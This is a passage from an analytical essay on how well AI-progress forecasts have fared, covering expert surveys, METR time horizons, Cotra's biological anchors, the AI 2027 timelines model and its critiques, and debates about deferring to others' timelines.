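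The LEAP experts were closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 they gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Many who gave low probabilities argued from the base rate: mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes were announced.

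One solution in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more would be 9% by the end of 2027 (1 − 0.96^2.3) and 19% by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.96^5.3). The panel's medians for AI were 10% and 20%, close to what one would expect if AI made no difference to how often anyone solved these problems. The match may be a coincidence, since people like round numbers and many experts gave much higher or lower figures. Some low forecasts also reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publishing a solution and receiving the award. But the panel as a whole gave little weight to the possibility that AI would change the rate within five years.

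### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd blames his own errors partly on expecting AI progress to return to its average pace. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one.

METR's measurements show how much this choice matters. METR estimates the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes with a given success rate. In March 2025 it estimated that the horizon for 50% success had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months during 2025. If the doubling time stays constant, a forecaster can use the formula

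future horizon = present horizon × 2^(t / d)

where t is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months.

In spring 2026 the LEAP panel forecast what the horizon for 80% success would be at the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours, and about 8.4 months of the year were left. If the 80% horizon doubles at the same speed as the 50% horizon, the old seven-month trend gives 3.4 hours and the 3.5-month trend gives 7.9 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the faster trend had continued.

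Expecting a return to the average is usually sensible, because an extreme observation is often partly luck. It is the right way to predict the grades of Julie, the early reader in Kahneman and Klein's example. But it can fail when the average itself has changed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose forecast appears in the collection *2025 in AI predictions*, expected a doubling time of about 170 days, or 5.6 months. This compromise between the two trends was closer than the panel's apparent guess but still too slow.

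Todd also says that he misread percentage scores. A system whose benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% has doubled the number of problems it can solve, and an equally large improvement from 10% would take it to 20%. Someone who reads the first rise as a gain of two points might expect the second to reach only 12%.

Benchmark scores cannot keep doubling, because they stop at 100%, but the odds of a right answer can. A score of 2% corresponds to odds of 2 to 98, and doubling them gives 4 to 98, or about 4%. If the odds double every six months, the score rises from 2% to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72% in three and a half years. A forecaster who adds two points every six months would expect 16% by then. Real benchmarks may not follow this curve, especially if their hardest questions are much harder than the rest, but the example shows why early scores can make later progress look unlikely.

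This mistake can't explain the errors about revenue or time horizons, because those are not percentages. Respondents to the 2025 survey thought of revenue as multiplying each year, but chose too small a multiple.

Superforecasters had a further disadvantage because they had earned that title mostly on short-range political questions, where the safest starting assumption is that little will change. In the 2022 tournament, that assumption worked well on most questions but badly on those about AI. In Hogarth's terms, the setting where they had learned did not match the one where they were now judging. They seem to be adjusting. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters who took both surveys raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier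 than the median expert expects.

### Company leaders

The leaders of AI companies made some of the boldest forecasts, and Todd thinks these turned out rather well, though most were slightly too optimistic. In his view, a reader who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as false. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If that is a fair test of what Amodei meant, his forecast took 18 months to come true instead of six, which is at the upper end of Todd's range. If he meant everybody's code, it may have taken longer.

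AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher on bold public forecasts. It counts one hit among the five forecasts it has settled. Its misses include Amodei's claim about code, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger is tiny, but its results differ from Todd's mainly because it counts a forecast that came true late as a miss, while he asks how late it was.

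Company leaders, unlike outsiders, see unreleased models and know how much their companies plan to spend on the next ones. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. LEAP panellists who gave AI a high chance of solving one often cited his statement. Others dismissed it as corporate talk, and one quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who thought AI was nowhere near solving one. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI's system solved 20 months after Hassabis spoke.

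But company leaders also want investors, customers and recruits to believe that progress is fast. A company that expected slow progress would have little reason to say so. When AI then improves quickly, we can't tell from the forecast alone whether the leader had good information or would have said the same without it.

Less prominent staff have some of the same information as company leaders but less reason to promote the company, so their forecasts could help separate the effects of information and incentive. *Introducing LEAP* reports that industry experts' forecasts were not systematically different from those of economists, computer scientists or policy researchers. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This suggests that working in the industry does not by itself make people as bullish as the leaders.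 However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about people with access to unreleased models.

The panel's most quoted disagreement with the leaders was hard to interpret because of how the survey phrased the question. It asked experts what share of panellists would later choose a "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields by 2030, as the closest match to reality. The institute first reported the answer, 23%, as the chance experts gave to that scenario. Critics pointed out that predicting a candidate will get 55% of the vote is not the same as giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning, and the institute corrected its wording.

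The leaders' most important claims are still unresolved, so their record so far consists of smaller ones. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things, and Altman said that AI with roughly human-level general ability would probably arrive before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term.

### A scenario from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* on the forum LessWrong. He later worked at OpenAI and led the AI 2027 scenario. The post describes the next five years one at a time. For each year, Kokotajlo chose the events that seemed most plausible to him given the events of the year before. He used some estimates of computing costs but didn't derive the story from a formula, so the forecast is mostly an informal judgement.

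Much of Kokotajlo's forecast was accurate. He expected companies to turn large language models into chatbots that people would enjoy talking to but find erratic. He expected enormous excitement about AI in 2023 and training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He also predicted that companies would later use trial-and-error training to turn language models into agents that carried out tasks, and that AI assistants would take off in 2026.

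He also made clear mistakes. He did not expect AI to match expert players of the board game Diplomacy until 2025, but Meta's Cicero played about as well as strong human players in 2022. He thought excitement about AI would fade in 2024, but it kept growing. Much of the story is about AI propaganda and censorship, which he expected to split the internet into separate political territories. This has not happened on anything like the scale he described.

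Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for most of these events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the scenario. It is also famous because it turned out well. If 1,000 people each made ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about 11 would get at least nine right, and people would remember those 11. Luck is unlikely to explain all of Kokotajlo's success, because his predictions were far more specific than coin tosses and he published them before most people had heard of language models. But to learn how reliable such scenarios are, we would need to know how many others people wrote in 2021 and how those turned out.

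*2025 in AI predictions* grades informal forecasts about 2025 and finds that they were mostly too optimistic, though people who make striking short-range predictions tend to expect a lot to happen. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, and a forecast of 1% would have had a much better Brier score. Yet the first solution came only about nine months later, while the researchers' median estimate of 2054 was off by some 28 years. Which forecast looks better depends on whether we score the yes-or-no question or the distance from the true date.

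### Do bold hunches win?

The record gives some support for trusting whoever expects the most from AI, but less than the number of misses suggests, because many of the misses have the same cause.

The same advances in language models raised scores on all four AI tests in the 2022 tournament, so the four results were not independent. If they had been, we could multiply each group's probabilities together. The superforecasters would then have given all four results a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. If we instead treat the results as one surprise and use each group's average probability, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, the factor is about 2.5. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, and it would be a mistake to count every benchmark result that has exceeded forecasts since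 then as further independent evidence against the cautious forecasters.

The superforecasters' caution made their AI forecasts less accurate, but it helped them on two questions about climate technology in the same tournament. Both groups expected too much progress on these questions, and the experts, who expected more, were further off. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

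Forecasters can't simply expect more from AI in every area either. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, scored ten predictions its author had made in January about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Overall, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the predictions, with several systems getting perfect marks at the 2026 olympiad, but no AI system had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests on its own. This may be partly because an answer to an olympiad problem is much easier to check than the arrangements for a wedding.

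Among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest. Those who gave later dates were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' record will look much worse, but largely because of the same underestimate of AI seen in the 2025 olympiad.

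## Explicit models of AI timelines compared with hunches

Most of the people who underestimated AI progress combined trends and arguments in their heads, so nobody can say exactly where they went wrong. A few forecasters have written out the whole calculation. In hiring and diagnosis, written formulas usually did at least as well as experts, but the formulas' designers had hundreds of similar cases to work with. Forecasters have no past case of machines learning to do most human work, so they have to guess many of the inputs to a model of AI timelines.

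### Biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked one of its senior researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. Her report compared the computation needed to train such a system with the computation companies would be able to afford. It worked roughly like this:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra could not measure this, so she used several "anchors" from biology. Some started from the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan. Another counted the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, most of which turned out to belong to nematode worms.
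2. Give each anchor a weight and combine them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the median as 10³⁵ operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³.
3. Project how fast the gap will close. Companies spend more each year, chips get cheaper, and better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations. Together these make up the growth in "effective compute".

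If growth is steady, the last step is a single formula:

years = log(needed / available) / log(yearly growth)

The gap was a factor of 10¹². In a 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, including 1.3-fold from better algorithms. Later data from Epoch AI put algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year. The table changes only that one input:

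| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (about Cotra's figure) | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| 1.7× (her main source, unadjusted) | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| 3.0× (Epoch AI's figure) | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |

The report's median was later, around 2053, partly because Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly once it became a noticeable share of the economy. But a wrong growth rate distorts the full model in the same way, because the error compounds. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year instead of 1.3, the total improvement is 2.3 times as large after one year and more than 4,000 times as large after ten.

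An error in the estimate of how much computation is needed matters much less. At Cotra's growth rate, a requirement ten times larger delays the predicted date by less than two years. Alexander notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor hardly changes the result, although many critics attacked the stranger anchors, such as the one involving nematodes.

### Where the low figure came from

Cotra's main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, halved about every 16 months. She suspected that progress towards general AI would be slower, because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do, so she lengthened the halving time to two to three and a half years. Epoch AI's figure implies a halving about every seven and a half months. Algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where there is still much room for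 improvement, than on tasks like AlexNet's.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* credits the commenter David Schneider-Joseph with pointing out another weak input. Cotra had estimated how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Schneider-Joseph also noted that the AlexNet study had looked at other tasks, some with halving times between 25 days and six months. Those were mainly harder tasks for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

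Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that she expected many readers to change her figure. Two critics pointed to the figure early. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned it almost as an aside, and in 2022 the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn guessed that the true rate of progress was higher.

In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Richard Ngo offers a less flattering explanation. He suggests that social pressure and vibes may have more or less determined Cotra's answer in advance. He thinks that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted some other input until the date sounded reasonable again. He attributes this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to dishonesty. His evidence is that in 2022 she moved her median to 2040, in the same direction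 as opinion around her, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

Alexander replied that Cotra had little room for adjustment, because the study of algorithmic progress she used was the only usable one at the time and most of her other inputs were about right. Ngo answered that there had been room, because Cotra's 2022 update shortened the timeline through about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

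In the table's simple version, Cotra's own adjustment to the AlexNet figure adds about four years, and relying on the AlexNet study at all adds about five. So her discretion over this input explains less than half of its error. Ngo's explanation could still be true of the other inputs, and he admits that it is worryingly hard to disprove. A written model shows which numbers its author chose, but not whether she would have kept them if the answer had been 2030.

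### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method well before anyone could see that the date it gave was probably too late. He argued that nobody knew how the brain's computation related to an AI system's, so averaging several guesses about that relationship would not help. He also thought that estimates of this kind tended to put AGI about 30 years away, no matter when someone made them. And he thought that if current methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably get there sooner with a different approach.

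The new approach hasn't clearly arrived, but Yudkowsky's conclusion that human-level AI would come before 2050 looks good. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that his reason was right too. In its account, AI sped up because developers learned to let models "think" for longer before they answer, which uses computation in a way Cotra had not modelled. Alexander sees this as a minor change in the trend. Yudkowsky has since written that he knew this development was coming but could not say so, and his 2021 essay does predict that future AI would use computing power "in a different way than you imagine".

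That line is too vague to settle the matter. Yudkowsky named no year because he feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He deserves some credit for giving reasons and disagreeing with a respected report, but the essay is much weaker evidence about his reliability than a list of dated probabilities would be.

### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* modelled when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

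The model's simpler method extends METR's time horizons. It starts from tasks that take a person 15 minutes, which AI systems could then do with 80% success, and assumes that this length doubles in 4.5 months. The authors gave roughly equal weight to two curves. In one, every doubling takes 4.5 months. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

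As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after less than four years:

| Months after the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about five working years) |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

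Both curves then rise faster still, because the model also assumes that better AI speeds up AI research.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked through the code. titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out that the 45-month limit does not depend on the starting point. An AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. When a Reddit user ran the whole simulation from 15 nanoseconds, its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

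AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that nobody should change the starting point alone, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, and a much weaker AI would begin with much slower doublings. It also defends the shape of the curve on the grounds that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that growth must speed up at some point before such an AI exists, but it doesn't show that the speed-up had begun in 2025 or that 10% is the right figure.

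titotal also found plainer faults:

- The authors' equation for how much AI speeds up research implied a far larger gain since 2022 than one of them had estimated himself. This was a bug.
- The second, more complicated method was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench. The simulation actually used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.
- A graph that the team shared widely did not show a typical run of the model.

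titotal then drew six curves through METR's 11 data points, each with a plausible story behind it. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The authors said they liked this part, and that it would have been at home on their own blog.

They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the bug alone moved the median forecast back by about nine months. With Lifland's inputs, all the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

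AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a December rebuild of an earlier model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had. The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's timelines shortened slightly again in the summer.

### A scenario that did better than its model

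Meanwhile, the AI 2027 scenario itself was holding up fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

Some individual results were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The best score on a test of fixing real software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. A company reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June. February's overall figure was 65% with every category weighted equally, and would have been 75% with every prediction weighted equally. If progress continued at 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from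 late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if computing power and staff grow more slowly, as the authors expect.

The scenario did this well despite its model's serious faults mainly because the model had not produced it. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's own median when the team began to write. Kokotajlo has said he based that median on arguments about training AI to act as an agent, together with a crude early version of the second method. The team then developed the story and the models side by side, and used the timelines model largely to check that 2027 was plausible. Lifland estimates that this model took about 5% of the work on the scenario. When the modelling helped push Kokotajlo's median back to 2028, the team left the story in 2027 because rewriting it would have taken a long time and changed little of the message.

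So the scenario's record is mostly evidence about the informal judgement of people who had followed AI closely for years, including one whose 2021 scenario had also done well. Many readers assumed the story came from the model, and the graphs on the website made that an easy mistake.

The grades are also a weak test of either the story or the model. Most predictions covered only the nine months after publication, and the participants in Dean and Lifland's survey had forecast 2025 about as well. The two curves in the table are almost the same after a year, at 1.6 and 1.9 hours. A single new model roughly doubled METR's measured figure in spring 2026, so a 20-minute difference was far too small to detect. The curves differ enormously after three years, which is when the choice between them matters.

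### One long argument or several rough ones

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote her report, had described the underlying choice between two ways of reasoning in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person follows one chain of assumptions to its conclusion. In cluster thinking, they look at the question from several rough perspectives and limit the weight of each according to how much they trust it.

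Suppose a long argument implies that one project would do 10,000 times as much good as another, and you think there is a 1% chance that the argument is right. A sequence thinker multiplies the two numbers and prefers the first project by a factor of 100. A cluster thinker treats the argument as one consideration in favour of the first project, and may still choose the second if experience and expert opinion both support it. Karnofsky thought that sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas and for showing others your reasoning, but that cluster thinking usually led to better decisions.

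Cluster thinking didn't prevent Holden Karnofsky from making a mistake about AI timelines. In 2021 he weighed Cotra's report together with surveys of AI researchers and estimates from base rates, and put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%. That was later than Cotra's own median, because most of the other sources suggested later dates than hers. Combining several views protects against a mistake in one of them but not against a mistake they share.

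Two other groups of forecasters also gave later dates than their models did. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated some of the inputs to Cotra's model and also gave an overall date. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their overall dates were later than the model implied when it used their own inputs. Nobody knows the true date yet, but AI has since progressed so much faster than they expected that the model's answer now looks better than their hunch.

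Forecasters who had contributed to the AI 2027 model made a similar adjustment. Their paper, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, warns that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Its results table shows that Lifland moved his median from the model's 2028 to 2030 to allow for factors the model left out. Later corrections pushed the model's dates back by about as much. His hunch that the model was too fast was therefore right about the model, although he based it on those missing factors and not on the bugs that titotal found.

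Karnofsky has also described a way to make a hunch more explicit without building a model, which he calls the "Bayesian mindset". You write down a probability and a value for each outcome. For example, if travel insurance costs $10 and you think there is a 1% chance of claiming a $500 refund, the insurance is worth $5 to you, which is less than its price. He admits that the 1% may be almost pure intuition. But once you have written down enough numbers, you can check how often you were right and learn which of your feelings to trust. Two people can also compare their numbers to find out whether they disagree about what will happen or about what they want to happen.

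A person who follows this advice still can't say where the 1% came from, but their hunch can now get a Brier score, unlike Yudkowsky's.

### Whether giving reasons makes judgement worse

Yudkowsky's fear that his numbers would be worse than his intuitions has some experimental support. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for a consumer magazine. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the trained tasters', compared with 0.55 for the other students. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons for choosing college courses made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

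Wilson and Schooler think people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter, and then change their opinion to match. It may be easier, for example, to say that a jam is lumpy than to describe its flavour. In a 1999 study, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found the same pattern in forecasts. Basketball fans who analysed their reasons predicted the results of tournament games less accurately than fans who did not.

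These studies were small, and larger replications of related findings have had mixed results. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested the claim that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought, and found no sign of this in an experiment with about 400 people. In 2014 a group of more than 20 laboratories confirmed that describing a face makes it harder to recognise afterwards, but the effect was much weaker when people described the face straight after seeing it instead of 20 minutes later. Neither replication tested the effect of giving reasons, so the jam result still rests on rather little evidence.

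Even if the effect is real, it is a poor reason to keep AI timelines vague. The students could taste the jam, and the fans had watched hundreds of games and seen who won, so their first impressions were based on relevant experience. Nobody has comparable experience with the arrival of human-level AI. The finding applies better to narrower impressions, such as an experienced tester's sense that a new model is slightly off, where having to give reasons might well lead the tester to abandon a sound judgement.

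The forecasting tournaments suggest the opposite, since volunteers who learned to start from base rates and argued with teammates became more accurate. Besides listing reasons for a feeling they already had, they looked for information that might change it.

### An error that others can find

A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* retells an old story about a retired engineer who finds the fault in a machine and marks the spot with chalk. He bills $500, of which $5 is for the chalk mark and $495 is for knowing where to put it. The commenter argues that any institution can order a 169-page report, but the knowledge that makes its conclusion correct is mostly tacit. That seems right about Cotra's report, whose weakest number came from a judgement about which study to trust. But the engineer could prove his skill by restarting the machine. Outsiders don't yet have a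 similar test for AI timelines, so they can't tell who has the relevant knowledge.

An outsider can check a model's parts. In 2025 John Croxton examined the version of Cotra's model that the researcher Tom Davidson had published two years earlier, which gave a median of 2043. When Croxton replaced its inputs with Epoch AI's figures, the median moved to 2030. Nobody could do the same with the forecasts of the thousand AI researchers whose median for a major mathematical breakthrough was 2054, because the survey recorded only their dates, not the assumptions behind them.

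This is also the main argument for publishing a model that is probably wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that posting a wrong answer at length is the way to get a critique as good as titotal's. The AI Futures Project argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", because people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school, for example, is betting on when AI will be able to do a lawyer's work, even if they never think about it.

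titotal's answer is that people were making life decisions on the basis of a toy model that looked like rigorous research, and should prefer plans that work under many different timelines. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of titotal's technical points but still defends using such models. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a model can help to show how wide a range of timelines a plan has to cover.

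Cotra's report could have done more of this. It gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the present median, and Hobbhahn argued it was overconfident because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers. In the simple version above, a forecaster in 2020 who thought effective compute might grow between 3-fold and 11-fold a year would have got a range from about 2032 to 2045, before allowing for doubt about the anchors.

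## Beliefs about AI timelines taken over from other people

Few people who hold a view on AI timelines have built a model like Cotra's or examined one in detail. Most heard a date, or an argument for one, from someone they trust. Even Cotra now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they know the same arguments she does and have far more hands-on experience with the newest AI systems.

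Cotra chose whom to follow on AI timelines and can explain why. In early 2025, LessWrong members argued about how many people with short timelines could also explain whom they followed and why.

### Whether anyone had checked

In a magazine essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) wrote that people who feared AI had helped to inspire OpenAI and its rivals, and that he saw no reason to think superintelligence was coming soon. In the debate that followed in the comments, one reader agreed that the arguments for short timelines were essentially vibes. Another thought they were weaker than their supporters assumed but still strong enough to act on.

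Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, then wrote that somebody once had a legitimate reason to expect AI soon, and many others can now recite it. In his view, these others already believed their date when they picked up the reason, and hadn't arrived at it by trying to work out when AI would come. Their belief therefore rests on vibes, even if the reason is good.

Eli Tyre, another long-standing member of the forum, disputed this. He said people should change their minds when they hear a good argument, whoever thought of it first. He thought some people only parrot what they hear, but most check whether it seems true. He said he hadn't come up with most of the ideas behind his own timelines, but he had evaluated them.

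This reply is strong because judging an argument is usually easier than inventing one. Few people could have designed METR's time-horizon measurements, but many can ask whether the tasks resemble real work. Most scientific beliefs also rest on reasons that their holders learned from others, so getting the reasons from someone else does not by itself make a belief vibes.

A third commenter argued that most people rely on vibes for almost any belief that is hard to verify, and that this often works reasonably well, so AI timelines are nothing special. Someone else added that specialising usually works better than trying to understand everything, and that a fast-growing field will be full of people who can't explain its main claims, whether or not those claims are true.

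Benson-Tilsen mostly accepted the broader point but thought it applied to fewer cases than it seemed to. For example, people whose wet clothes have gone mouldy a few times learn not to leave clothes wet, and serious students of mathematics have to verify many difficult things themselves. He also argued that a consensus on timelines deserves less trust than most, because the field is very uncertain and has unusually strong hype and deference.

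His best example was the origin of COVID. Some communities have a strong vibe that the virus came from a market, and others have an equally strong vibe that it came from a laboratory. If two opposing communities are the same size, half of their members are wrong, whichever origin is correct. Agreement feels the same in both, so members can't use it to work out whether they are right.

The example suggests checking whether other groups with access to the same facts have reached a different conclusion, rather than distrusting all absorbed beliefs. Nearly every community agrees about which mushrooms are poisonous, but groups disagreed about AI timelines. At about the time of the exchange, some forecasters expected superhuman AI within a few years, while AI researchers in a large survey typically thought a major mathematical breakthrough was decades away.

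Benson-Tilsen promotes human intelligence enhancement as a way to reduce the risk from AI. He reported that he had asked more than five funders about it, and all of them told him it didn't matter because timelines were short. He concluded that a largely vibes-based consensus had come to determine how nearly all the money meant for reducing existential risk was spent.

A handful of conversations, reported by someone who wants the money to go elsewhere, is weak evidence for that. A funder can also act on a short timeline without being confident in it. A commenter on *Broad timelines* argues that most people should focus on short timelines partly because their work has more leverage if AI comes soon. Suppose a funder thinks there is only a 25% chance that AI arrives within ten years, but that a grant aimed at that case would do five times as much good, if it happened, as a grant aimed at later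 AI would do if AI came later. The first grant is then worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, and the second 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. This funder would choose the same grant as one who had copied a short timeline from someone else, but only this funder could show the calculation behind the choice.

### A test of understanding

Benson-Tilsen said he could tell that most people had not checked because they couldn't have an interesting conversation about the subject. Someone who has thought about a claim can offer examples that survive questioning, open questions, and sensible cruxes (points that would change their mind). He added that several people passed this test even though he thought they were wrong.

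The test takes little effort and catches problems that a confident tone can hide. But the intensive-care nurses, who at first couldn't explain how they recognised sick babies, would fail it, and Larrick and Feiler's eloquent astrologer might pass. It works better for timelines than for nursing, because nobody has had the practice they would need to form reliable but unexplained hunches about when human-level AI will arrive. It also needs a fair examiner, but people tend to find a conversation more interesting when they half agree with what is said.

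Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a long discussion with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, gives an example of passing. Demski defends a probability of around 50% that AI able to improve itself rapidly and without limit will exist by 2029. He begins with a simple trend. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023 and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He says it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level.

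Benson-Tilsen answers that it would be no coincidence, since the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski accepts that this defeats the argument as he had stated it. He then explains why he still expects progress to continue. Companies had already raised the ceiling twice, first by training models on people's judgements of which answers were better, then by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. He volunteers evidence against his own side as well. When he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it would usually produce a plausible proof with a basic error hidden in it. (He wrote this before the AI proofs of 2026.)

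Mateusz, an audience member, compared this to whack-a-mole, saying that Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness Benson-Tilsen named but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that AI developers can keep trying until something works, and that AI doesn't need every human ability before it can speed up its own development.

Demski had examples, open questions and cruxes, and he gave up a bad argument when he saw why it was bad. But he says that for several years his timelines had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. He expected superintelligence in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen, and in less than ten years after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo.

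So the test can show that a person understands the arguments, but not that the arguments determine the date. Demski knew good points on both sides, but they didn't settle how much each should count. He seems to have taken that weighting from the people around him. Few people report this about themselves, but there is no reason to think Demski is unusually suggestible. Anyone who notices their own estimates swinging in the same way could write one down after each such conversation and use the middle of the range instead of the latest one.

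Benson-Tilsen relies on informal judgement too. When Tyre offered him a bet on the next five years of AI, he said he was not really into formal betting and was speaking from "informed priors and impressions." He has defended this elsewhere, pointing out that people constantly rely on judgements they couldn't turn into a bet, such as whether a defendant acted on purpose. He thinks he should be able to say that AI systems plainly don't understand things without first having to define a test. That is reasonable in conversation, but it gives outsiders no way to score his judgement. When neither person's impressions have been scored, it is hard to settle a dispute between them by asking which of them is more interesting.

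### How a large crowd can rest on very little evidence

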